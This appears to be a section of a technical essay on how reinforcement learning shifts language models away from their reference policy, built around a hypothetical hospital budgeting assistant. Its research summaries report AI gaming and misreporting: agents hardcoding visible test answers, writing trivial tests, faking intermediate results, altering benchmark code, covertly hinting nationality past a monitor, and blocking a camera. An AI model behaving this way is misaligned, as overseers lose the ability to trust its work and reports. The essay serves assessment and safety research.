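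A cautious board would want the imitator to stop and ask about the plan without hospitals, even if its members then needed a small trial before they could answer. This remedy helps much less when the gap comes from conflict. If past budgets chose the neonatal plan and the hip plan equally often, all the leading hypotheses will give each plan a probability of about one half. The imitator then has almost no reason to ask, so a reward model's slight preference for the hip plan can still determine which plan is chosen.

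## Measuring how far finite training moves a model

The calculations so far show what a policy could do within a given limit. An actual training run stops after a finite number of steps and produces one policy, which may be far from the worst that the limit allows. Measurements of trained models can show how far training moves them, but how much the results reassure us depends on what we think training produces.

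### Habits or search

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. The hospital's assistant would be one if it preferred tampering with its scoring program to writing a good budget that went unscored. Turner argues that the usual training methods don't produce such agents, because reward raises or lowers the chance that the model repeats what it just did, which builds habits rather than a desire for high scores. He limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy by trial and error without planning ahead.

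Critics reply that people do plan ahead, at least for important decisions, and that any AI system capable enough to worry about will too. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines and disputes a broader argument that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for example economically, and because training may produce it even if nobody intends it to. In a stronger version, a system can't be much use on new problems unless it searches through possible plans for ones that do well by some standard.

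These views predict different things about gaps from unfamiliarity. If training leaves habits, an assistant trained on ordinary budgets should keep writing ordinary budgets unless its reward favoured steps away from them. If training teaches search, the assistant might work out the plan without hospitals when given a hard enough request, even if no such plan ever came up in training. Examples of models cheating on their tasks don't show which view is right, because a model that writes a test's expected answers directly into its program may just be repeating something that training rewarded.

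Most measurements show how training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs on familiar kinds of requests. They are therefore fairly direct evidence of how the model usually responds, but weaker evidence of what it would find if it searched.

### Does training leave the base model's repertoire?

Much of the evidence comes from RL with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores each output. Researchers often use pass@k to test whether this training gives a model new abilities. They draw k outputs for each problem and count it as solved if at least one passes the check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will usually fail at pass@1, but has a 92% chance of success at pass@256.

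Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this test on models before and after training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

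Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers took the 25 hardest problems that the base model could solve in a set of school mathematics problems and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution was valid. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. On two competition problems, the base model gave the trained model's answers about as much probability per token as it gave the more typical of its own answers.

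Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's reasoning, widened the range of problems the model could solve. An assessor should therefore check where a model's training examples came from, because the model may have acquired some of its abilities from another model.

If reinforcement learning only amplifies what the base model already does fairly often, gaps from unfamiliarity are less of a concern. Making a one-in-a-thousand answer certain takes 6.9 nats, and doing so need not make the plan without hospitals more likely. But pass@k usually misses outputs much rarer than one in k. At k = 1,024, the test has about a one in a million chance of finding a plan that the model writes once in a billion attempts. Even if training made that plan a thousand times more likely, the test would almost certainly still miss it.

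Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, found a case where training produced correct answers that they could not sample from the base model. They trained a model to look at pictures of mazes and write out the moves to the exit. The training mazes needed at most five moves and two turns. The trained model could solve some mazes that needed six or seven moves, while the base model solved none of them, even with hundreds of attempts per maze. Both models failed at eight moves or more. The trained model also did better on two tests with real maps, which it had not trained on.

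The base model scored zero on five-move mazes, even with 512 attempts. A program that picked moves at random would match the right path once in 1,024 attempts on average, so it would have a 39% chance of solving such a maze within 512. The base model probably kept making the same kinds of mistakes, and training moved it away from them. Its score of zero doesn't show that the right path was too hard for it to produce.

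The reward also guided the model far more than a pass-or-fail check would have, because it gave credit for each move that matched the known path before the first mistake. A model that got two moves right could learn to get three right, and then four, without ever having reached the exit. A budget assistant could move towards a health system without hospitals in the same way if its reward model scored each cut in beds slightly higher than the one before.

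### Why rare outputs are hard to reinforce

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that training can first narrow a model's repertoire and later widen it. They analyse a simple case in which each answer is a single token. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The expected change in the logit of token v in one training step is

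η · π(v) · [ (1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u) ],

where η is the learning rate, A(v) measures how much better v scores than the average sample, and the sum runs over all other tokens u. The whole expression is multiplied by π(v), so a very rare answer hardly moves, however good it is.

Suppose an assistant writes a standard budget 60% of the time, a poor budget 39.9% of the time and an excellent budget 0.1% of the time, with rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and 1. The standard budget's logit rises over 300 times as fast as the excellent one's, and the excellent budget becomes even less likely. Once the poor budget has disappeared and the standard one is at 99.9%, the average reward is 0.8002. The standard budget's reward is now slightly below average, so the excellent budget starts to become more likely, but only if it still turns up among the samples.

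Yao and colleagues cite other researchers' long training runs, including the ProRL project, as evidence that models can eventually reach new kinds of solutions. Their own analysis leaves out KL penalties and the limits that training methods put on each step, so it doesn't predict when a model in a real run would start to reach new kinds of solutions.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite order in *Ring-Zero*, where they trained a trillion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning without starting from any human-written reasoning. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They think training first unlocked dormant abilities in the base model and then made the model use them more reliably. Stopping early is therefore not a dependable way to keep a model within its original repertoire, since the early steps may be the ones that widen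 it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Yao and colleagues count a model's repertoire as wider when a correct answer's probability rises above 1/k. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, that counts as a new ability at k = 1,024 but as amplification of an existing one at k = 10 million. Someone assessing the hospital's assistant can avoid this question by measuring how many times more likely training has made unfamiliar plans.

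Training can only reward answers that the model samples, which gives some protection even without a KL penalty or an accurate reward model. Suppose a run samples ten million budgets and the reference policy writes the plan without hospitals once in a billion samples. If that probability didn't change during the run, the plan would have only about a 1% chance of ever coming up. The protection weakens if the reward favours intermediate steps, as it did in the mazes, or if rewarding one plan makes similar plans more likely. The second can happen because a model uses the same parameters to write all its plans.

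### The nearest policy that passes

Many policies can earn a high score, and reinforcement learning may tend towards those near the starting policy. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that this is why a model forgets less when it learns from its own current outputs. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, summarize the idea as a bias towards solutions with minimal KL divergence from the base model.

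Suppose 5% of the reference policy's budgets pass a pass-or-fail check. The closest policy that always passes drops every failing budget and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions. Each passing budget becomes 20 times as likely, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. This is the same policy as a quantilizer that samples from the top 5%. If training ended there, the probability of the plan without hospitals would go from one in a billion to at most one in 50 million.

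Real training runs don't end exactly at the nearest policy. The trained models that Yue and colleagues tested had lost some of the base model's correct solutions, all of which the nearest policy would have kept. A policy that always writes the same passing budget, which the reference policy wrote once in a thousand attempts, is 6.9 nats from the reference and has made that budget a thousand times more likely. So RL's Razor is a reason to expect short distances, but an assessor would still have to measure them.

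### When reasoning stops looking like human writing

Models trained with verifiable rewards usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and often only the answer affects the reward. Sullivan and Koller studied what happens to this reasoning, called the chain of thought. In some models it has become ungrammatical or hard to read. For example, they reproduce a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes "Ear illusions." as a complete sentence.

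They call this change language drift and define it as

drift(π) = average over prompts of KL( H ‖ π ),

where H is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can calculate H exactly, so they treat it as a fixed unknown. The order of H and π matters. This is the divergence of people from the model, so it is large when the model no longer writes things that people do write. The KL budgets discussed earlier measure the divergence of the trained policy from the reference, which is large when the model writes things that the reference rarely would.

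The table shows how much the order matters in two examples. In the first, the reference policy writes the neonatal plan and the hip plan equally often, and training reduces the probability of the neonatal plan to one in a million. In the second, training raises the probability of the plan without hospitals from one in a billion to one half and leaves the proportions of the other plans relative to one another unchanged.

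| Change during training | Trained policy from reference | Reference from trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly drops the neonatal plan | 0.69 nats | 6.2 nats |
| Writes the plan without hospitals half the time | 9.7 nats | 0.69 nats |

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that if only the final answer earns a reward, drift can grow without limit while the reward never falls. To prove it, they take the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write and attach the best answer to it. They then mix the starting policy with one that always writes this output, and steadily increase the second policy's share. The reward never falls because the attached answer is the best one. The probability of every other chain of thought approaches zero, so the drift tends to infinity.

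In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict a fixed set of worked examples, including their reasoning. The second theorem is that the model's drift stays below some fixed limit if its predictions never become worse than they were at the start. This is because a model that stopped writing the kinds of reasoning in the examples would predict them badly. The limit may be very high, though, since the examples may be unlike anything people write.

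According to the third theorem, any limit on drift also limits the reward, and some looser limit would always allow a higher reward. This is less worrying than it sounds, because drift as defined here can be infinite even when a model's reasoning reads perfectly well. The highest-scoring policy never gives a wrong answer, while people sometimes do, and that difference alone makes its drift infinite. If people answer a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time, a model that is right 99.9% of the time must have a drift of at least 0.37 nats, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time must have at least 1.1. Both amounts are small, and a model could drift that far without changing how it writes.

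Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't know how much drift real tasks require. They argue that human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers on problems people can't solve, so the words of a model that wrote such reasoning and still answered correctly must have changed their meaning. But a model could also find a correct argument that nobody had thought of and explain it in plain English. People would be very unlikely to write that argument, so it would count as drift, although anyone could read it.

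### Two models drifted and one did not

To see whether drift happens in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, running reinforcement learning five times and supervised fine-tuning five times on each model. They couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points and had three other small models guess the answer it was leading to, without showing them the question. In a second test, the guesses came from other runs of the same model, trained with the same method.

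The last two columns of the table give the difference in legibility between the two training methods, summed over the ten points. Negative numbers mean reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow. For these columns, the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

| Model | Base accuracy, counting the first or last answer | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility to other models | Legibility to its other runs |
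|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it solved afterward. But it often gave a correct answer and then invented and answered another question, so the checker read the wrong answer. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour and mostly doesn't happen when training only sharpens behaviour the model already has.

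This fits their results, but the researchers tested only three models, and Qwen may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to how new the task was. The comparison also favours fine-tuning, which trained the models on easy-to-follow worked solutions. Some of the difference may come from confused reasoning instead of a new way of writing. In one example, Llama mixed up the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which could just be a weak model's mistake. The researchers used only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems, and they didn't test the third theorem.

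The last column suggests that Llama and Gemma drifted in a different direction in each run. This drift makes it harder to use one model to monitor another's reasoning, even if both were trained the same way. An assessor also has reason to compare several runs, because a choice that changes from run to run probably reflects chance differences in training rather than the human judgments in the data.

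None of this shows that a model has reached outcomes that people don't rank. The hospital's assistant could propose an ordinary budget after reasoning in an unreadable shorthand, or a health system without hospitals after reasoning in clear prose. Drift matters mainly because it makes the assistant harder to check. If clinicians can't follow its reasoning, they can't tell whether it chose the hip plan over the neonatal plan because of patients' needs or a quirk in its reward.

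### How current recipes use KL penalties

Several recent training recipes have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for RL with verifiable rewards, omits it, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in doing so. Yue and colleagues also removed the penalty when they compared training methods, so that it would not limit what the models learned.

DAPO still limits how much each step can change the policy. Once a token has become 1.28 times as likely as it was when the model wrote the sample, that sample no longer pushes it higher (the figure is from *The Choice of Divergence*, 2025). But this doesn't limit the total change over a run. If a token kept turning up in the samples and became 1.28 times as likely at each step, its probability could rise from one in a billion to one half in just over 80 steps.

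Where developers do use a penalty, it can be very weak. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek-R1's penalty strength as 0.001. If a correct answer earns one point, then by the formula for the KL optimum, a lead of about 0.02 points would raise the plan without hospitals from one in a billion to even odds. Training may stop long before it reaches that optimum, but a penalty this weak does very little to prevent that shift.

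Tang and colleagues used an even weaker penalty of 0.0001 in the first stage of training their trillion-parameter model, and replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which allowed the policy to keep moving. If an unfamiliar plan became ten times as likely in each 400-step period, it would be a billion times as likely after 3,600 steps, even though the policy had never moved far from its current reference. In the second stage, they removed the penalty so that it wouldn't restrict exploration.

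They had a practical reason to use a penalty in the first stage. When they trained a smaller model with 104 billion parameters without one, the software that generated the samples and the software that trained on them gave increasingly different probabilities for the same text, the outputs lost their variety and the reward crashed. With the penalty, training was stable. So even a penalty far too weak to keep out unfamiliar plans can be useful for numerical stability.

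Stronger penalties can instead stop a model from improving. Huang and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters until its performance on new problems peaked, then continued training with penalties of different strengths for moving away from that version. Without a penalty, performance on new problems fell while the training reward kept rising. Penalties of up to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A penalty of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

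The reward in this experiment checked answers against the correct ones, so the model wasn't exploiting a faulty score. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the direction of the penalty, which discourages a policy from writing what the reference rarely writes but barely discourages it from dropping what the reference does write. The model could therefore come to rely on a few shortcuts that worked on its training problems and lose more general methods. They found that stronger penalties greatly reduced the divergence of the trained policy from the reference, but divergence in the other direction fell much more slowly. Yue and colleagues also found that a small KL penalty didn't preserve variety. Their model with the penalty had about the same pass@1 as the one without, but a much lower pass@128.

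To remedy this, Huang and colleagues include a correct answer from the reference policy in every group of samples the model learns from, and they change the training objective so that the model can keep exploring. *The Choice of Divergence* changes the penalty instead. One version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two, so it also counts outputs that the trained policy has dropped.

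Keeping the reference's variety would help with gaps from conflict, because an assistant that still writes both the neonatal plan and the hip plan can show both to the board. It would help much less with unfamiliar plans. In the example where the policy writes the plan without hospitals half the time, the divergence of the reference from the trained policy is only 0.69 nats. A developer who cares about both kinds of gap needs to track the divergence in both directions.

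These recipes come from published research, and other developers may use different ones. Anyone assessing a closed model should ask its developer how strong the penalty was, when training used it and how often the reference changed.

### What an assessor should record

The most useful measurements need preparation, because an assessor can't compare a trained model with a reference policy that nobody saved. The table lists what to record, in order.

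| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Types of plan that the original reference writes | How common unfamiliar plans are before training, and how often each side of a conflict wins | Plans too rare to appear in the sample |
| Samples written during training | The first unfamiliar plan that training could have reinforced | Plans that the model will write only after training |
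| Scores on training requests and on new ones | Habits that work only on the training requests | Gaps, where no correct score exists |
| Divergence from the original reference, in both directions | Rare outputs that have become common, and common ones that have disappeared | Whether the plan changed or only its wording |
| Types of plan that the trained model writes | Changes in what it proposes | Differences within each type |
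| Choices made by several separate runs | Choices that depend on accidents of training | Biases that all the runs share |

The assessor should first sample a few thousand budgets from the reference policy, using requests that the hospital will actually make. Clinicians can sort the budgets into types and mark any they wouldn't know how to judge. If they mark none of 3,000 budgets, the assessor can be 95% confident that the reference policy writes such budgets less than once in a thousand samples on those requests.

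During training, the developer should keep the samples and search them for plans like the ones clinicians marked, and for anything that fits none of the types. This can give the earliest warning, so that the developer can stop the run or change the reward before such a plan becomes common. The search should also cover partial steps toward these plans, such as budgets with steadily fewer beds.

The assessor samples budgets from the trained policy and calculates ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) for each whole budget. The average estimates the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference, and the largest values correspond to the sampled budgets that training amplified most. To estimate the divergence in the other direction, the assessor samples budgets from the reference and averages ln(π₀(y)/π(y)). Both calculations should use the original reference, even if the developer replaced it during training.

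The assessor should check what produced a high figure before treating it as a warning. In a budget of 2,000 tokens, a change in style that adds just 0.01 nats per token adds 20 nats, about as much as making a one-in-a-billion plan nearly certain. The assessor can tell the two apart by comparing how often each type of plan appears before and after training. If the types are as common as before, the model has probably changed only how it writes. If hip plans have risen from half of all budgets to nearly all of them, the assessor should find out what in the reward favours them, and repeat the training with different random seeds to see whether they become dominant every time.

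The dispute over habits and search needs a different test, run after training. The assessor can give the assistant harder requests, such as halving costs without lengthening any waiting list, and allow it increasing time to reason. If it keeps proposing familiar budgets or reports that it can't meet the target, that is some evidence of habits. If plans that clinicians can't judge become more common as it reasons longer, the distance training moved the model on ordinary requests is a poor guide to what it will propose.

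## Testing whether longer tasks weaken the limits

So far, the hospital's assistant has mostly written one budget and stopped. Developers also use language models as agents, which take many actions over a long task before anyone scores the work. Longer tasks could weaken the limits on these agents in three ways. Small departures from the reference policy can add up over an episode, the finished work can be too large for people to review, and training on the final result can reward steps that nobody would have approved individually.

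Most of the evidence on long tasks is about judgments that people could make but don't have time for. If an agent leaves a serious fault somewhere in 50,000 lines of code, any competent programmer who found it would call it a fault, so it is a clear violation. When a gap comes from unfamiliarity, people couldn't judge the outcome even after reading everything. An experiment can therefore show that long tasks overwhelm reviewers without showing that the tasks lead to outcomes people can't rank.

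### How divergence adds up

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the KL divergence over an episode of T tokens is

KL(episode) = E[ KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T ].

Here KL_t compares the two policies' probabilities for token t, given the episode so far, and E is the average over episodes that the trained policy produces. The formula is the chain rule for KL divergence. Replies from users or software add nothing to the sum, because their probabilities given the history are the same under both policies.

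An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to only 0.3 nats over a 300-token answer, but to 1,000 nats over a million-token task. If the reference policy writes the plan without hospitals once in a billion episodes, a limit of 0.3 nats keeps the trained policy's probability of writing it below about 2%. A limit of about 21 nats lets the trained policy write the plan every time, and a policy that averages 0.001 nats per token reaches that total after 21,000 tokens.

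A limit on the average also lets the policy concentrate its divergence. It could copy the reference policy almost everywhere and use all 21 nats on the sentence that abolishes hospitals. A cap of 0.001 nats on every token would prevent such a jump but still allow a steady drift. For example, the policy could raise the probability of one option in an even choice from 50% to about 52%. Over 10,000 such choices, it would pick that option about 220 more times than the reference policy would on average, which is more than four times the standard deviation under the reference policy.

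Length has a different effect if the developer uses a penalty instead of a limit. Suppose the assistant makes one decision a week, β is 0.05, and running the hospital in an unfamiliar way earns an extra 0.01 points of reward per week. Suppose the reference policy would adopt and keep this approach in one episode out of a billion. By the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, the odds that the optimized policy does so are about 1 to 30,000 in a one-year episode, about even in a two-year episode, and more than 30,000 to 1 in a three-year episode. The odds rise because the penalty for switching applies only once, while the extra reward accumulates every week.

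This doesn't happen if the assistant can earn at most one point for the final result, because a longer task then offers no more reward. But some penalties could weaken with length even then. With β at 0.05, a divergence of 21 nats lowers the reward by about one point if the developer adds up the penalty over all tokens, but by about a millionth of a point if the developer averages it over a million tokens. An assessor told only that β was 0.05 doesn't know which method the developer used.

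Cohen and colleagues tested their silent teacher in longer chats while keeping the KL budget for the whole chat the same, so the average budget per token fell. Even so, with a total budget of 10 nats, empty replies made up about the same share of the teacher's replies as in shorter chats, and with 20 nats they made up a larger share. Once the teacher had gone silent, staying silent used almost none of the budget, so longer chats contained more silence. The researchers advise developers to consider total KL divergence rather than KL divergence per token.

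That result comes from one model in one role, but the same thing could happen to any agent that reads its own history. If the hospital's assistant has closed a few beds every week for a year, a good predictor will expect it to close a few more. Further closures then use very little of the budget.

A fixed total budget allows very little divergence per token on long tasks. Twenty nats spread over a million tokens is 0.00002 nats per token, which is too little for even a slight change in writing style. A total small enough to keep out rare plans could therefore prevent most useful training. This is another reason to measure divergence on types of plan as well as on tokens.

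### When tests stand in for human review

A manager can check a paragraph of a budget in a minute or two, but someone who checked 200 lines of code an hour would need 550 hours to check a 110,000-line program. Developers therefore rely on automatic tests, and coding agents keep revising a program until it passes them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests overstate a program's quality.

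The researchers set 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that each checked one feature. They held back a second set of tests that combined the features, as real use would. In the database task, separate visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test might need both in one query. The specification required such combinations, and a reference program passed both sets.

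The researchers subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible one and called the result the "reward hacking gap". It measures a shortfall in quality, not outcomes that people don't rank. They measured it over about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source agent OpenCode, which they ran with several models.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the shortfall grew with task size. The 90th-percentile shortfall, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst shortfall was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the shortfall on any single task.

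| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The last column, calculated from the paper's averages, suggests one reason for the trend. The longest tasks have about as many visible tests as the shortest, so they have nearly nine times as much code per visible test. This is realistic if developers can't write tests as fast as agents write programs. But it means we can't tell from the results whether length would still matter if the number of tests grew in proportion.

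Better tests don't always help either. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the shortfall fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it rose by 25 points on a C compiler, which translates C code for a computer to run. It barely changed on several other tasks.

Typical runs still had a shortfall after many rounds of revision, and the worst cases often got worse. In one run on the C compiler task, the agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later selected a program that only stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones.

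An earlier version of the study found a similar pattern in 43 tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors. Agents often made a piece of code faster in isolation without speeding up the full job that used it. The difference between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of search to 57.8 after 100.

Stronger models tended to have smaller shortfalls. Zhao and colleagues ranked models by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that is only a rough measure of how well a model builds software. They found that nearly all the models did equally well on visible tests, while the stronger ones did much better on hidden tests. Every model still had a shortfall, including Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had shortfalls of roughly 43 to 48 points.

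### Gaming or plain incompetence?

An agent can have a large shortfall without gaming the tests. Suppose its program is a genuine attempt at the task that handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent. The program passes 95% of the tests that check one feature but only about 77% of those that combine five, a shortfall of 18 percentage points.

Much of the evidence in *SpecBench* fits this explanation. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but didn't share information, or the program missed unusual cases. Weaker models had larger shortfalls, as we would expect if combining features is hard. In several tasks, even showing the agents tests that combined features made little difference.

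The researchers also used a different set of tests to evaluate a 186,000-line compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of this 14.5-point shortfall came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which its original tests had never covered. The median shortfall for autonomous agents on this task was 55 points, so human guidance may have helped, although the supervised compiler was also a much larger project.

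We can partly separate the two explanations by tracking the hidden score during a search. If it stays level while the visible score rises, the agent may be unable to combine features. If it falls, optimization is replacing real quality with passed tests, as happened when the search dropped the real compiler. The shortfall grows in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the shortfall alone.

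The danger is much the same either way for someone who relies on the visible tests. A hospital that checked each department's budget separately could approve a plan in which two departments had booked the same operating theatre. But people could easily judge that plan once they noticed the clash. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* also depend on existing judgments, because somebody had already decided what the programs should do.

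### Plans that nobody would approve step by step

Reinforcement learning on final results gives early actions credit for what happens later. An agent can therefore learn a first step that looks harmless and pays off only through a second step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking if at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it changes what each action earns:

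ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval of the action

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be for the rest of the task. It must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still make long-term plans, but it gains nothing in training from setting up a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

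The researchers tested this in three small settings, using the same step-by-step rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made it easy to write code that passed. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

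In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the monitor didn't detect it. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to hint at nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing it.

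The third was a grid game in which an agent was supposed to push only one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in, so an agent could score twice by blocking the camera's view. Only an agent that optimized over multiple steps learned to do this, and one that optimized a single step at a time never did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference and began testing learned approval signals.

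Whether MONA prevents reward hacking depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The trained model then learned to pass hints to the frozen one, and reward hacking returned. So an overseer who approves whatever worked last time brings the problem back.

MONA also has drawbacks. It can't be expected to find excellent strategies that look wrong to experts, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top Go players first took for a mistake. It doesn't stop one-step exploits, and an agent may still gain from misleading its overseer about the current step. Each step must also be small enough to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for then-current systems and preferred better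 monitoring.

In the hospital, MONA would work best when clinicians could judge a plan by examining it step by step. They would have to consider where the steps lead, as with the weekly bed closures. Clinicians might also understand every step towards a health system without hospitals and still be unable to rank that outcome, so they need the option of withholding approval.

### Exploits in longer chains of tasks

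The *MONA* experiments were designed to reward a multi-step exploit. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) looked for exploits in more ordinary work, such as processing data and searching logs, where agents could also finish the task honestly. Thirteen models had access to files and programming tools, and automatic rules flagged actions such as faking an intermediate result or altering the code that measured performance.

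DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, used exploits in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, used them in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, but their later training differs in more than the use of reinforcement learning, so Thaman treats the result as an association and not a clean test of cause. Comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed the same pattern but were even less controlled.

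The smallest figures need some caution. The paper gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% in each of four types of task, but its stated design has only 60 separately scored steps per type, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. The large difference between the two models is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which later steps needed the results of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to four, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. If each step had an independent 2% risk of an exploit, the rate would rise smoothly, from 4% over two steps to about 10% over five and 13% over seven. The sharp jump suggests that something about the fifth step matters more than length.

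In all four types of task, the fifth step was the first that the agent couldn't check, because the scoring used hidden data. Thaman suggests that this makes shortcuts more attractive. That is plausible, although each model attempted only five chains of each length. Again, people had already decided what a correct answer was, but the agent couldn't see the check.

Thaman tested the effect of difficulty with versions of the tasks that needed more honest work but offered the same opportunities to cheat. A typical honest solution went from 12 tool uses to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from zero to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 from zero to 1.2%, though neither increase is statistically significant on its own. Stricter checks and less access to irrelevant files cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss in successful work. So some of the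 risk in long tasks comes from how developers set them up.

### Once an agent finds a flaw

The simple calculation for chains assumed that each step was independent, but an agent may remember a flaw it has found. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed hidden shortcuts in text games so that software could record exactly when a model used one. In one experiment, three models each played 20 series of ten word-guessing games and kept their memory between games. The models often needed several games to find the shortcut, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

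This is a small experiment with one game, and two other models never used the shortcut in it. A model that remembers where an answer is can look there again without any new tendency to cheat. The instructions didn't forbid reading other files, so some models may have treated this as allowed. In other experiments, forbidding exploits made them less common but didn't stop them.

An agent that remembers a flaw can use it many more times over a long task. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of finding a flaw in each of 100 tasks. If it forgets the flaw every time, we expect the flaw to affect two tasks. If it remembers the flaw and always uses it again, we expect about 57. The hospital could reduce this risk by clearing the assistant's memory between budgets, though the assistant would also lose useful experience.

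As with the silent teacher, an early check is more useful than a late one because it can stop a pattern before it becomes part of the agent's history.

### An experiment on judgments that don't exist

None of these studies asked people to rank unfamiliar outcomes. To find out whether longer tasks produce more gaps, researchers could train an assistant to manage a simulated hospital for one, five or twenty years, using the same reward model each time. They would also run the untrained reference policy for the same periods. Clinicians would then compare the resulting hospitals in pairs and say whether one was better, both were equally good, or they were unable to compare the two.

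Review time would be the most important thing to vary. Some clinicians might have ten minutes, and others two days in which they could question the simulator freely. If "can't compare" became much less common with more time, the clinicians had judgments that a short review failed to draw out. If it stayed as common, people may have no judgment to give. The thousand-dollar test would help separate these cases from ties, and asking for similar past cases would help separate unfamiliarity from conflict. The researchers should also include some plans with obvious faults to check that the clinicians are paying attention.

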